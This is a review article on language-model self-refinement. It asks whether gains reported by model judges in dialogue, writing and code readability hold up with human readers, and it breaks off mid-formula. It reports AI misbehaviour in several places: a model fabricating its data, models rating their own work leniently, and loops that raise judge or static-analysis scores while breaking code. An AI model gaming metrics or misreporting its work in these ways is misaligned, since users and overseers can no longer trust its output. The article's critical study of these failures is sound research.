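# Self-refinement on open-ended writing, dialogue and code style: do the reported gains hold up with human readers?

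## How a model revises its own work, and how the result is scored

Self-refinement is a way to get better text from a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes a draft, comments on it, and uses the comments to rewrite it, with no outside feedback or further training. Researchers have tried this on chat replies, stories, essays, translations and computer code, and have often reported that the rewrites were better than the first drafts.

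A story has no answer key, though, so researchers usually have a language model do the scoring also, sometimes the same one that did the rewriting. A model in this role is called a "judge". A higher score from a judge does not show whether human readers see the same improvement.

### The loop

Write M for the model and x for the task, say a conversation that needs a next reply. The model first produces a draft:

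y₀ = M(x)

It then receives the task and the draft again, with an instruction to criticise, and produces feedback:

fₜ = M(x, yₜ)

A third instruction asks for a rewrite that takes the feedback into account:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, yₜ, fₜ)

The subscript t counts rounds of comment and rewrite, so y₀ (round 0) is the first draft and y₃ is the text after three rounds. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its best-known form. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the draft reply is only that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the reply contains no information about the game and shows little grasp of what the user wants. The rewrite adds a mention of quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and a question about whether the user has played before. The same model writes the draft, the feedback and the rewrite,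 and only the instructions differ from step to step.

The loop also needs a stopping rule. Madaan and colleagues allow at most four rounds and stop earlier if the feedback indicates that the text is good enough. *R2-Write* (2026), on open-ended writing, stops when the score reaches a set target. Other experiments fix the number of rounds in advance. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 rewrites scientific abstracts ten times.

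Systems differ in how many earlier drafts and comments they show the model. The general version of SELF-REFINE keeps all of them in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake, but the version for making code more readable includes only the latest code and the latest comment. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, vary the number, showing the commenting role and the rewriting role either one or three earlier rounds each.

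The methods also differ in which version they return, though it is usually the last one. In their dialogue experiment, however, Madaan and colleagues return the reply with the highest total score in the model's own feedback, excluding the first draft. Selecting by this score favours replies that the model overrates, and excluding the draft forces a change even when the draft was the best version.

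The idea goes back to two projects. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human examples to critique summaries and then repair them. In one case, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the setting was a video game, and the repaired version put the kingdom in Minecraft. At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticise its own harmful replies against a written principle and revise them, four times in a row, and then used the revisions as training data.

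Some of the improvement that follows feedback may come from making a second attempt. Bai and colleagues found that writing a critique before the revision made no noticeable difference for their larger models. A recent test with current models partly supports this. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote small data-analysis projects and revised them twice after a model had graded them. (The grader was usually a different model, so most of these runs are not strictly self-refinement.) The average score, given by the six models that had not written the project, rose from 58% to 73% with feedback, and to 65% when the writers revised twice with the same time and tools but no feedback. Much of the remaining difference came from one writer, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept making up its data until a grader's feedback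 pointed this out. Excluding that model, the averages are 78% with feedback and 74% without.

### Scoring without an answer key

A sum can be checked against its one right answer and a program against its tests, but a reply about table tennis has many good versions, and sensible readers may rank them differently. Researchers therefore use four substitutes for these checks: people's choices, judges' scores, proxy measures and checklists.

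The most direct way to score a revision is to show a person the draft and the revision and ask which is better. The revision's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, which is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, readers choose the revision 45 times, the draft 20 times, and neither 35 times. The win rate is 45% if ties count against the revision, 62.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 69% if ties are dropped. The comparisons should also be blind, meaning that readers don't know which text is the revision, and the order of the texts should vary. Madaan and colleagues kept their comparisons blind, but did the reading themselves in the main human evaluation. Pan and colleagues instead had readers score single essays against a rubric, a written list of the qualities to look for, and no reader saw more than one version from the same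 run of the loop.

A judge can work in the same two formats, and the choice of format affects the result. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a judge had ranked second and reworded them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared two answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored each answer alone. On pairs matched for quality, four judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, yet gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the same pairs. Self-refinement can easily make a text longer and more assured, so a judge that must pick a winner may prefer the revision even when only the tone has changed.

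A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge the same pairs fifty times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. The two answers were close in quality, which makes this a hard test, but a draft and its revision are often close as well. One of the judges favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. Scoring against a rubric does not fully remove order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that scores shift with the order in which the prompt lists the possible marks and the criteria.

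Presentation still influences newer judges. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and citation marks to answers without changing their substance, and on one set of questions GPT-5.5 chose the version with these additions 85.8% of the time. Strict instructions to ignore such features removed the bias, but the judges then began to call ties on pairs where human annotators saw a real difference. So a tie from a judge may mean that the two texts are equally good, that the case is uncertain, or that the instructions have made the judge less sensitive to differences.

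It matters just as much whether the judge takes part in the revision. An in-loop judge supplies comments or scores that steer the rewriting, while an outside judge only scores the results. A higher mark from an in-loop judge is weak evidence of improvement when the rewrite followed that judge's advice. *STRIVE* (2026), a study of texts written to a requested degree of plausibility, accordingly treats such scores as self-evaluation and not as an independent check. In Alexander's experiment, models on average marked their own final projects about 9 percentage points above the mean mark from the other six, though Claude Opus 5.5 marked its own 7 points below. The average gap mixes self-preference (a judge's tendency to rate its own text above what its quality warrants) with general leniency, because models that were generous to themselves tended to be generous to everyone. Using an outside judge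 removes the loop's influence on the scores, but not the effect of tastes that language models share.

Proxy measures are things a program can count, such as comments per line of code, that stand in for quality. They are easy to compute and repeatable, but a model can raise them without helping any reader. A checklist breaks one task into yes-or-no requirements, which makes disagreement less likely but measures only what is on the list. *R2-Write* scores the key points of each request separately from general writing quality.

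### Splitting a reported gain

Suppose a judge and a group of people score the same texts on the same scale. Let J be the judge's average score, H the average human score, and G = J − H the judge-human gap. Give the draft the subscript 0 and the revision the subscript 1. Since J = H + G for each version, subtraction yields

J₁ − J₀ = (H₁ − H₀) + (G₁ − G₀).

When a model revises its work, the gain in the judge's score equals the gain in the human score plus the change in the gap between them (judge score minus human score). This follows from arithmetic, whether the judge or the humans are right.

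In an invented example, revision raises the judge's score from 6 to 8 and the human score from 6 to 6.5. Human readers confirm only half a point of the judge's 2-point gain, and the gap between the two scores grows from 0 to 1.5. If revision keeps raising the judge's score without improving the quality that score is meant to measure, this is called reward hacking.

A judge can measure a gain correctly even if its scores are far from those of human readers, as long as the error is constant. If it always scores one point higher than the readers, it will give a rise from 7 to 7.5 where they give one from 6 to 6.5, and the gain is the same. Alexander compared the seven graders with teaching assistants on student projects, over items worth 100 points, and GPT-6 Sol marked on average 48 points lower than the assistants did. That grader shouldn't be used to set students' grades, but it could still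 measure improvement accurately if the gap was the same before and after the revision.

That proviso often fails. In *STRIVE* a judge from the Qwen family was more generous than a GPT judge with texts from a single pass (51.7% against 28.3% for one method) and less generous with texts from repeated revision (48.7% against 74.8%). One judge's figures show a rise of more than 46 points, the other's a slight fall. Human readers could have agreed with one of them at most, so whatever such readers would have said, at least one judge's gap moved by some 25 points. (Across a wider set of models the Qwen judge does report a large gain, but for part of that set its own feedback had steered the revision.)

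The gap can move in either direction. Bai and colleagues warn that the scores of their preference model, a judge trained on human choices, become less reliable at high values, and repeated revision pushes a text's score into that range. The opposite happens when a draft reaches the top of a judge's scale, because its score cannot rise however much the draft improves. In Alexander's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the projects it graded.

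Random error in the scores has to be considered separately. Alexander had graders mark the same final project three times, and the marks differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the score changes from one version to the next were no larger than this variation in a grader's own marks.

The same logic applies to win rates, but with a single number, because one comparison covers both texts. The judge's win rate equals the human win rate plus the difference between them, provided ties are counted alike. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study a correction based on this. People read a random subset of the pairs, and the researcher calculates how far the judge's win rate exceeds theirs on that subset, then subtracts the excess from the judge's win rate on the rest. If a judge prefers the revision in 80% of 2,000 pairs, and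 its rate on 200 further pairs is 15 points above the human one, the corrected figure is 65% (these numbers are also invented). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead correct for the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, which also requires human labels. When draft and revision are scored separately, people have to read some of both, because a check on drafts alone leaves G₁ unknown.

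### The limits of human ratings

H is itself a noisy measurement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, with ties allowed, and their agreement gave a kappa of 0.52 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judge in that study matched the majority of the raters on 81% of pairs. Such a figure can overstate or understate a judge's quality, depending on how large the majorities were.

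Noise on this scale limits what a small study can detect. If single ratings of a text have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, then with 25 essays and three readers for each version, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/75), or roughly 0.25. The invented half-point gain from earlier would be about two standard errors, just enough to take seriously, but with ten essays it would be too small.

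Adding more readers will not settle every disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts who differ over subjective quality may be applying different standards, in which case averaging their judgments hides a real difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that disagreement between models and people was concentrated in texts that also divided the people. Sometimes there is also little left to improve. When the subject experts in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) picked an original answer as the best, they said 42% of the time that it needed no more work.

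Results also depend on what readers are told to look for. In earlier work, Anthropic asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless of two replies, which probably rewarded models for dodging the question. For *Constitutional AI*, workers were told that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question. The measured difference in harmlessness between two of the older kinds of model was then much smaller than before. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions, but they had also changed crowdworker suppliers, so the cause is not quite certain.

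## Dialogue replies: the 2023 Self-Refine experiment

Papers on self-refinement often cite SELF-REFINE as evidence that a language model can improve its own prose. Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The gains varied widely by task. They were at most 0.2 points on school mathematics, where every problem has one right answer, but GPT-4 gained 49 points on casual conversation, the largest gain of any model on any task. All three models are now obsolete, but the dialogue experiment is still worth studying because both a model judge and people compared the revisions with the drafts.

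### Ten qualities, three points each

The conversations came from FED, a dataset that Mehri and Eskenazi published in 2020 for testing chatbots. It consists of casual chats, some between a person and a chatbot and some between two people. The model read a conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next reply.

The same model then scored this reply on ten qualities: whether it was relevant, informative, interesting, consistent with the conversation, helpful, engaging, specific, safe and fluent, and whether it showed an understanding of the user. Each quality was worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 30, and the model gave a short reason for each score. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the field, reprints one of the worked examples that showed the model how to score replies. In it, the user suggests talking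 about Taylor Swift, and the chatbot replies that this sounds like a good topic. The reply gets 3 points each for consistency, safety and fluency, 2 for relevance, and 1 for each of the other six qualities, for a total of 17.

As this example suggests, a bland reply already gets full marks for being safe, fluent and consistent. Nearly all the remaining points are for information, interest, specific detail and encouragement to keep talking. The list has no criterion for being short or for sounding like something a person would say in a chat.

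The model then rewrote the reply using the scores and reasons, for up to three rounds, and the rewrite with the highest total score became the final reply.

In the published table-tennis example described earlier, the draft is about ten words long and the rewrite is at least 25. The feedback concerned two of the ten qualities, engagement and understanding of the user. The question the model added improves the reply because it gives the user something to answer. The new remark about reflexes counts as information on the ten-quality scale, but someone who wants to play table tennis probably knows it already.

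### What the judge and the readers chose

A judge compared the final reply with the first draft in 342 conversations. People made the same comparison in about 100 conversations for each model, and could choose "both" if they had no clear preference.

| Model that wrote and revised | Judge: revision / draft (%) | People: revision / draft / tie | People's win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6 / 36.4 | 36 / 23 / 41 | 61% |
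| ChatGPT | 59.9 / 40.1 | 48 / 18 / 50 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 74.6 / 25.4 | 54 / 16 / 30 | 77% |

The judge's two figures for each model add up to 100, so they either exclude ties or split them between the two sides. If they exclude ties, the last column is the right comparison, and people liked the revisions about as much as the judge did. The judge's win rate is 2.6 points above the human one for GPT-3.5, 2.5 points below it for GPT-4, and 13 points below it for ChatGPT. If the figures split ties, the comparable human figures are 56.5% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4. The judge then overstates the revision's win rate by 6 or 7 points for these two models, but most of the preference for the revisions remains.

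The human result is much firmer for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. If readers had no preference, a split at least as wide as GPT-4's 54 to 16 would almost never occur, while one at least as wide as GPT-3.5's 36 to 23 would occur about 12% of the time. The most common verdict for GPT-3.5 was a tie.

The ChatGPT row contains an error, because its three human figures add up to 116 instead of 100. In a second table in the same paper, Madaan and colleagues give a single human result for dialogue: 47.58% for the revision, 19.66% for the draft and 32.76% for neither. The three rows above total 138 wins and 57 losses, which match these percentages to within a hundredth of a point if there were 290 comparisons. That leaves 95 ties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for 71 of them, so ChatGPT probably had 24 ties, not 50. However, the caption of the second table gives 150 examples per dataset, which does not fit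 these percentages. On this reading, ChatGPT's 48 wins and 18 losses are correct, and so is the 73%. Across all three models, people chose the revision in 71% of the comparisons where they expressed a preference.

People confirmed the judge's result, by a wide margin for two of the three models. The strength of this evidence depends on who those people were and what they were comparing.

### How independent the readers were

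Madaan and colleagues call the raters in the dialogue test "annotators", but these were apparently the researchers themselves. The comparisons were blind, but the raters knew what their method tended to produce, and a reply that adds a fact and ends with a question for the user is not hard to recognise. Ratings from readers with no stake in the method would have been more convincing, even if these raters were fair.

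The raters also had the list of ten qualities that the model had used to score and rewrite its replies. Their choices are therefore a good test of whether the rewriting improved those qualities, but a weaker test of whether the replies were better to receive. Someone chatting about table tennis has no list, and might find a reply too long or too eager, faults that none of the ten qualities covers. Madaan and colleagues describe the refined replies as more engaging and interesting and "generally more elaborate". They did not compare drafts and revisions of equal length, so it is unclear how many of the 138 wins were due to elaboration alone. Judges often favour longer answers too, so their agreement with the raters does not rule out length as the reason.

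That agreement was also looser than it first appears. For dialogue, the judge and the people agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that the judge picks the revision with probability p and the people pick it with probability q, and that their choices are otherwise unrelated. They will still agree at a rate of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Averaged over the three models, the revisions' win rate is 66% with the judge and 71% with people, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.66 × 0.71 + 0.34 × 0.29, or about 57%. The observed agreement, also 71%, is a third of the way from there to perfect agreement, a kappa of roughly 0.33, assuming that the observed figure leaves out ties. The judge and the people both preferred the revisions overall, but they often disagreed about which ones were better.

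It is also unclear which model was the judge. Madaan and colleagues name GPT-4 in the main text but text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, in the appendix on dialogue. Both were also among the writers, so in either case one of the three rows has a model judging its own work. If the judge was GPT-4, it gave its own revisions the highest win rate. But self-preference is unlikely to explain much of that, because the human raters favoured GPT-4's revisions just as strongly.

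### A first draft with instructions to be dull

The most serious problem is with the prompt for the first drafts. Madaan and colleagues write in their paper that it asked the model to do well on the ten qualities. Kamoi and colleagues looked up the prompt in the project's released code and found that it does list mostly desirable traits, such as being relevant, informative, consistent and helpful. But it describes the "interesting" trait as "not interesting", and the "engaging" trait as "not very engaging" and not encouraging further conversation.

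The scoring prompt then deducted points for these faults, and the rewriting step fixed them. If the table-tennis draft came from the drafting prompt, it lacked a question because the instructions told the model not to encourage further conversation.

The human raters may well have been right to prefer the revised replies to the drafts, but the comparison cannot show that the loop caused the improvement. A plain request for an interesting and engaging reply might have produced the same text at the first attempt. That would have taken one call to the model, whereas three full rounds take seven, or eight if the last reply is also scored.

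Kamoi and colleagues use this case to separate two claims that papers in this field often treat as one. The first is that a model can improve on its best first attempt. To test this, researchers have to write the first prompt as carefully as the later ones and give it the same information. The second is that the final text is better than what a different method would produce, such as generating several texts and picking the best. For this test the first attempt can be weak, but the rival method has to be strong and use a similar amount of computation. The dialogue experiment meets neither set of requirements, because its drafts came from a prompt that asked for faulty replies and it compared the final replies only with those drafts.

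Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems in other studies. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, the researchers had not asked the model to avoid harm when it wrote the replies that it later revised. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study up to early 2024 had shown models correcting themselves under fair conditions using only their own feedback, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. This conclusion may not fully apply to conversation, because much of the evidence comes from arithmetic, factual questions and programming, and a model may be better at noticing that a reply is dull than at noticing errors. Their criticism of the Self-Refine prompt still holds, but they did not rerun the experiment with a better prompt, so it is unknown how much of the 71% would remain.

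### Faulty feedback and good rewrites

Madaan and colleagues also categorized the faults in a sample of the dialogue feedback. The feedback was incorrect in 25% of cases, too generic in 30%, and gave the wrong score in 10%. In one case, the model gave a reply full marks for being informative because the reply offered encouragement and reassurance. If the categories don't overlap, nearly two thirds of the sampled feedback was faulty. But the paper doesn't report how large the sample was, and the sample may have included only cases where something had gone wrong, so the percentages can't be safely applied to the whole experiment.

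The rewrites had their own problems. In 25% of cases the model ignored the feedback. Told that a reply contained no new information, for instance, it thanked the user warmly and asked which podcasts they would recommend, still without offering any. In 20% of cases the rewrite introduced a new problem, and in 10% bad feedback led the model astray. In 60%, on the other hand, the rewrite was sound although the feedback was wrong or generic. (These figures add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap or refer to different totals.)

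Madaan and colleagues take the 60% as a sign that the method is robust, but it also raises doubt about what the feedback contributes. If a reply gets better even when the criticism of it is wrong or empty, something else must be improving it. That may be the rewriting prompt, which contained worked examples of weak replies turned into livelier ones, or the chance to try again without the instruction to be dull. Bai and colleagues' finding that critiques made little difference for their larger models adds to the doubt. Having the model rewrite its replies with no feedback could have settled the question, but Madaan and colleagues report such a test only for other tasks.

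### Angrier reviews and catchier acronyms

Two of those tasks also had human ratings. In sentiment reversal, the model turns a positive review into a very negative one, or the reverse. Given a review that called some food amazing, GPT-4 first called the food atrocious. The feedback was that this was already very negative but should be more so. The model then called the food so abysmal that tasting it was a nightmare, and in the next version called it revolting. At this point the feedback was a complaint about the words "amazing" and "loved it", which were in the original review but not in the rewrite.

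The judge chose the version that better fitted the target sentiment, and the human raters likewise chose the version that followed the instruction more closely. The raters picked the revision in 75% of comparisons and the draft in 21%, or 78% to 22% with ties dropped. This result was to be expected, because the loop kept asking for more negativity. Neither comparison measured whether the last version was a better review.

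The drafts were at a disadvantage here too. Kamoi and colleagues found that some of the worked examples for the first draft only toned a review down, from very positive to positive or from positive to neutral. The examples for the rewriting step all had a very negative review as their target, and they included feedback that the text had to be "extremely vile and negative".

For acronyms, the model had to find a good short name for a long title. The raters preferred the revision in 45% of comparisons and the draft in 12%, with 43% ties, so the revision won 79% of the decided cases. Successive revisions did not improve steadily. In one example, the model scored its own four versions 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The second was easy to pronounce, the third was not, and the fourth was a slight variation on the second. The method therefore keeps the version with the best score rather than the last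 one.

Madaan and colleagues also used these two tasks to test what the feedback adds. For sentiment reversal with ChatGPT, the revision scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. For acronyms with GPT-3.5, the scores were 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0. Feedback was therefore essential for sentiment reversal, where it told the model which direction to revise in, but much less important for acronyms, where the model mainly needed another try.

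A further control tested whether the loop wins only because it produces several texts. ChatGPT wrote four first drafts, and the refined text had to compete against all four. For acronyms the refined text won 33% of the time and lost 16%, with 51% ties. For sentiment reversal it won 40% and lost 6%, with 54% ties. (The titles of the two charts seem to have been swapped, since the other figures in each match the main results for the opposite task.) This is decent evidence that revision did more than give the model extra attempts. But all four drafts came from the same first prompt, and a weak prompt would weaken all of them, so the control doesn't address the objection about prompts. Madaan and colleagues report no such control for dialogue, where that objection is strongest.

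### Later tests with readers

No later study appears to have repeated the dialogue experiment with a sound first prompt and independent raters. The closest recent work differs from the original in important ways.

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a system of language models that writes counter-narratives, texts meant to answer a harmful or misleading story, and revises them according to a judge's scores. The researchers first had two people compare 360 pairs of texts from the revision process to check whether people preferred the higher-scoring text. Based on the results, they changed their prompts, adding naturalness among other things. They then built 480 new pairs, half meant to differ clearly in quality and half meant to be about equal. People reliably preferred the refined text in the first half and showed no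 consistent preference in the second.

The evidence that readers can notice what a judge-driven loop improves is better here than in the 2023 ratings. But since the researchers constructed the pairs to show large or small differences, we can't tell from the result how often readers would prefer an ordinary revision to its draft. The success also came after people had helped correct the prompts. Naturalness is among the qualities missing from Madaan and colleagues' list of ten.

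*From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) describes an emotional-support chatbot trained on pairs of replies. Each pair contained the model's own first reply and a better one, which came from a person, from GPT-4 or from the model's own revision. All three sources helped. The model's own revisions gave smaller gains at first, but the gains continued over further rounds of training because the improved model could keep producing new revisions. This suggests that the revisions were useful for training, but it doesn't show whether readers preferred each revision to its draft.

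Other recent results give little reason to expect a gain as large as the one from 2023. *RefineBench* (2025) found that newer models improve little by revising alone when their answers are scored against a fixed checklist. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, human experts wrote the critiques, and the benefit to readers was still uncertain. When subject experts chose one of these revised answers as the best, they said it needed no more work 52% of the time, compared with the 42% mentioned earlier for originals, but the difference between the types of answer could easily be due to chance.

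## Code readability: automatic measures and developers' ratings

Code has one advantage over conversation as a test of self-refinement, because researchers can run a program before and after the rewrite to check that it still works. Whether it is easier to read is a matter of judgment, as with prose. Most researchers have avoided that judgment by counting features of the code, such as comments. A few have asked programmers to judge readability, but none of them asked whether a model's later rewrites are better than its first.

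### Names, comments and functions

Madaan and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks, including code readability. They took 300 programs from CodeNet, a large collection of programming competition entries. GPT-3.5 started from a finished program instead of writing a first draft. It criticised the program's readability in free text, edited the program to address the criticism, and repeated both steps until it had done them five times.

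The score used three proxies for readability: the share of variables (named values in a program) that had meaningful names, according to a language model; the number of comments per line; and the number of functions (self-contained blocks of code). All three averages rose over the rounds of refinement. For comparison, people rewrote 60 of the programs by hand to make them more readable.

| Who rewrote the programs | Share of meaningful names | Comments per line | Functions per program |
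|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.653 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, critiques at temperature 0 | 0.628 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
| GPT-3.5, critiques at temperature 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

(Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words.)

At the higher temperature the model scored higher than the people on every measure, but the people were trying to make the programs readable, not to raise these counts. The people's rewrites averaged 0.70 functions, so at least 30% of them had no function at all, which may be the right choice for a short competition entry. Madaan and colleagues report no test in which anyone read the two sets of rewrites side by side, and no check that the model's versions still ran correctly.

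Their published example begins with a program of one line:

`print((int((int(eval(input()))+1)/2)))`

The program reads a number, adds one, halves the result and drops any fraction, so 7 and 8 both give 4. After two rounds, the model has spread this over five lines, which store the input as `num_input`, convert it to a whole number, add one, halve it to get `num_result`, and print that.

A beginner would probably find the five lines easier, because each does one thing and there are no nested brackets to match up. But once the program has added one to `num_input`, the name is misleading, because the value is no longer what the user typed. The model also kept `eval`, which runs whatever the user types as code and is both unnecessary here and unsafe. Many Python programmers would prefer two lines:

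```
n = int(input())
print((n + 1) // 2)
```

This version might well score worse than the model's, since `n` is not a descriptive name. None of the three versions has a comment or a function, so the proxy measures could reward only names. None of them explains that the program halves a number and rounds up, which is what a reader most needs to know.

The main results for this task use only the share of well-named variables, which Madaan and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate. It rose from 37.4% to 51.3% with GPT-3.5 as the writer, from 27.7% to 63.1% with ChatGPT, and from 27.4% to 56.2% with GPT-4. The loop starts from a given program, so all three models should have the same starting score if they worked on the same programs and GPT-4 labelled the names consistently. Madaan and colleagues don't explain why GPT-3.5's starting score is about 10 points higher than the other two. The samples or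 the labelling may have differed, or the "before" figure may come from a plain one-step rewrite. The 10-point difference is not much smaller than GPT-3.5's gain of 14 points, which was not statistically significant by their own calculation.

No human result supports these figures either. Madaan and colleagues say in their methods that people compared the revisions with the originals on four tasks, including code readability. Their table of human results covers only the other three (dialogue, sentiment reversal and acronyms), and they report how often GPT-4 agreed with people only for those three. ChatGPT's gain of 35 points in code readability was its largest on any of the seven tasks, but it was measured only by a model's judgment of variable names.

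### Newer models settle on a style

More recent loops use stronger models and more elaborate scoring. In CodeQUEST, a system by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o scores a program on qualities that include readability, maintainability and security, explains the scores, and then rewrites the program to address its own comments. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) reports that CodeQUEST improved 41 of 42 examples in Python and JavaScript, mostly in the early rounds. GPT-4o is an in-loop judge, so its own scores would be weak evidence. Liu and colleagues also compared the results with three standard tools: Pylint (Python style breaches and likely errors), Radon (complexity) and Bandit (security risks). CodeQUEST agreed with these tools better than a baseline did. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o was just overrating its own work, but none of the tools measures how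 well a person understands the code.

Peitek and colleagues studied what GPT-5.1 changes when it repeatedly rewrites the same program. They used 230 Java files from an open-source collection of textbook algorithms. The files already followed good practice, so there was little to improve. They also made two damaged versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. GPT-5.1 rewrote every version five times under each of three instructions, which asked it to improve readability in general, with special attention to names, or with special attention to comments, producing 10,350 programs. The model wrote no critique between rounds and was given only the latest version, so the experiment tests repeated rewriting without the feedback step of full self-refinement.

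Under the general instruction, GPT-5.1 made most of its changes in the first round, which left only 45% of the lines in the undamaged files unchanged. The next four rounds left 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% unchanged. The average number of methods (Java's name for functions) rose from about three to about six, and the code grew from under 60 lines to about 73. Short comments inside the code almost disappeared. The researchers repeated the experiment on 17 files from projects that began after the model's training data ended, and found the same pattern of large early changes followed by small ones.

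By the 2023 proxy measures, this is a mixed result, with more functions but fewer comments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, released about three years apart, both rewrote code to make it more readable, but one added comments and the other removed them. Peitek and colleagues point out that a comment may record why the code takes an unusual approach or how somebody fixed a bug, which a reader cannot recover from the code itself. But a wrong or outdated comment is worse than none, so counting comments cannot show whether a deletion was useful or harmful.

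### What it means when the changes stop

Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal idea of an "optimally readable" version and moves towards it. The evidence supports something weaker. Let R(y) be the program that comes back when the model is asked to make program y more readable. The changes stop when

R(y) ≈ y,

that is, when the model returns roughly what it was given. This is a fact about the model's preferences. A tool that put every comment in capital letters would also stop after one pass, with nothing left to capitalise, and no reader would be better off. Stability does have practical value, since a team can plan around an assistant that stops making changes, but it doesn't show that the final version is better than the original or than the first rewrite.

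It is also doubtful that the model moves every program towards one ideal form, because the three versions of each file did not consistently become more alike. On the researchers' similarity scale, where 1 means identical, the original and the version without comments started at 0.98, since they differed only in their comments, and fell to about 0.87 after five rounds. The other two pairs rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. The scale is a rough guide, because it covers only lines that the researchers' program could match between two versions. The versions did, however, come to resemble each other in general shape, with about six methods each.

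GPT-5.1's preference for six methods over three also depended on the wording of the instruction. When the instruction emphasised names, the model left the number of methods almost unchanged, but it never stopped renaming things. In the undamaged files, renaming affected about 20% of lines per round on average, compared with 5% under the general instruction, and it stayed near 20% in the later rounds. Some names changed back and forth. The model had no record of earlier rounds, so it could keep switching between two names that seemed about equally good. A proxy measure that counts meaningful names would not fall as a result, but a programmer who had learned the old names would have to learn new ones each time.

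The rewriting also broke some programs. Of the 230 files, 154 had usable tests. Peitek and colleagues ran 59,489 tests on the different versions of these files, and 1,070 tests failed. Some tests had also failed on the original files, and the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The typical fault affected an unusual case, such as empty input, and left the rest of the program working. Someone judging readability by eye could easily miss such a fault and might prefer the broken version.

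### When the measure steers the rewriting

Unlike in self-refinement, a revision loop can take its feedback from the tools that count problems, which shows what happens when a proxy measure becomes the goal. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, had GPT-4o write programs for 470 requests and revise them for up to ten rounds, using problems flagged by Pylint and Bandit. With up to five problems shown to the model at a time, the share of programs that broke a style convention fell from 86% to 11%, and the share with a security problem fell from 45% to 15%.

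The same two tools guided the rewriting and scored the result. The system also kept a new version only if its overall score was at least as good as before, so that score could not get worse. Blyth and colleagues call the style conventions "readability", but no programmers rated the code, and some of the rules cover things a reader cannot see, such as spaces at the end of a line.

One of their examples shows that a rewrite can pass automatic checks and still not work. The original function counts the rows in a database table. Bandit flagged the way it pasted the table's name into the database query, because an attacker might be able to insert commands there. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder for the database to fill in. Pylint also flagged a variable called `e`, which GPT-4o renamed `db_error`. Blyth and colleagues count both problems as resolved. But SQLite, the database system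 in this example, accepts placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new function can only print an error message and return nothing.

Tests are meant to catch this kind of failure. If an earlier version passes them, the system rejects any rewrite that fails. If both versions fail, it keeps the one with fewer or less serious flagged problems. Both versions often failed, since only about 47% of the programs passed their tests after ten rounds, up from 37%. In addition, 5% of the proposed rewrites had more security flaws than the version they were meant to improve.

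*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) describes a case in which raising one score made code harder to read. The code was decompiled, meaning that a tool had reconstructed it from a compiled program, and it was full of names like `local_48`. A model repeatedly revised it so that, when recompiled, its structure would be closer to that of the original program. Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95 within a few rounds, but the code lost readable features it had gained earlier. In one example, a running total called `result` became `rax`, the name of a storage location in the processor.

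The researchers responded by adding readability to the score. A third of the new readability score depends on how predictable a small language model finds the code:

LS = 1 − s/10,

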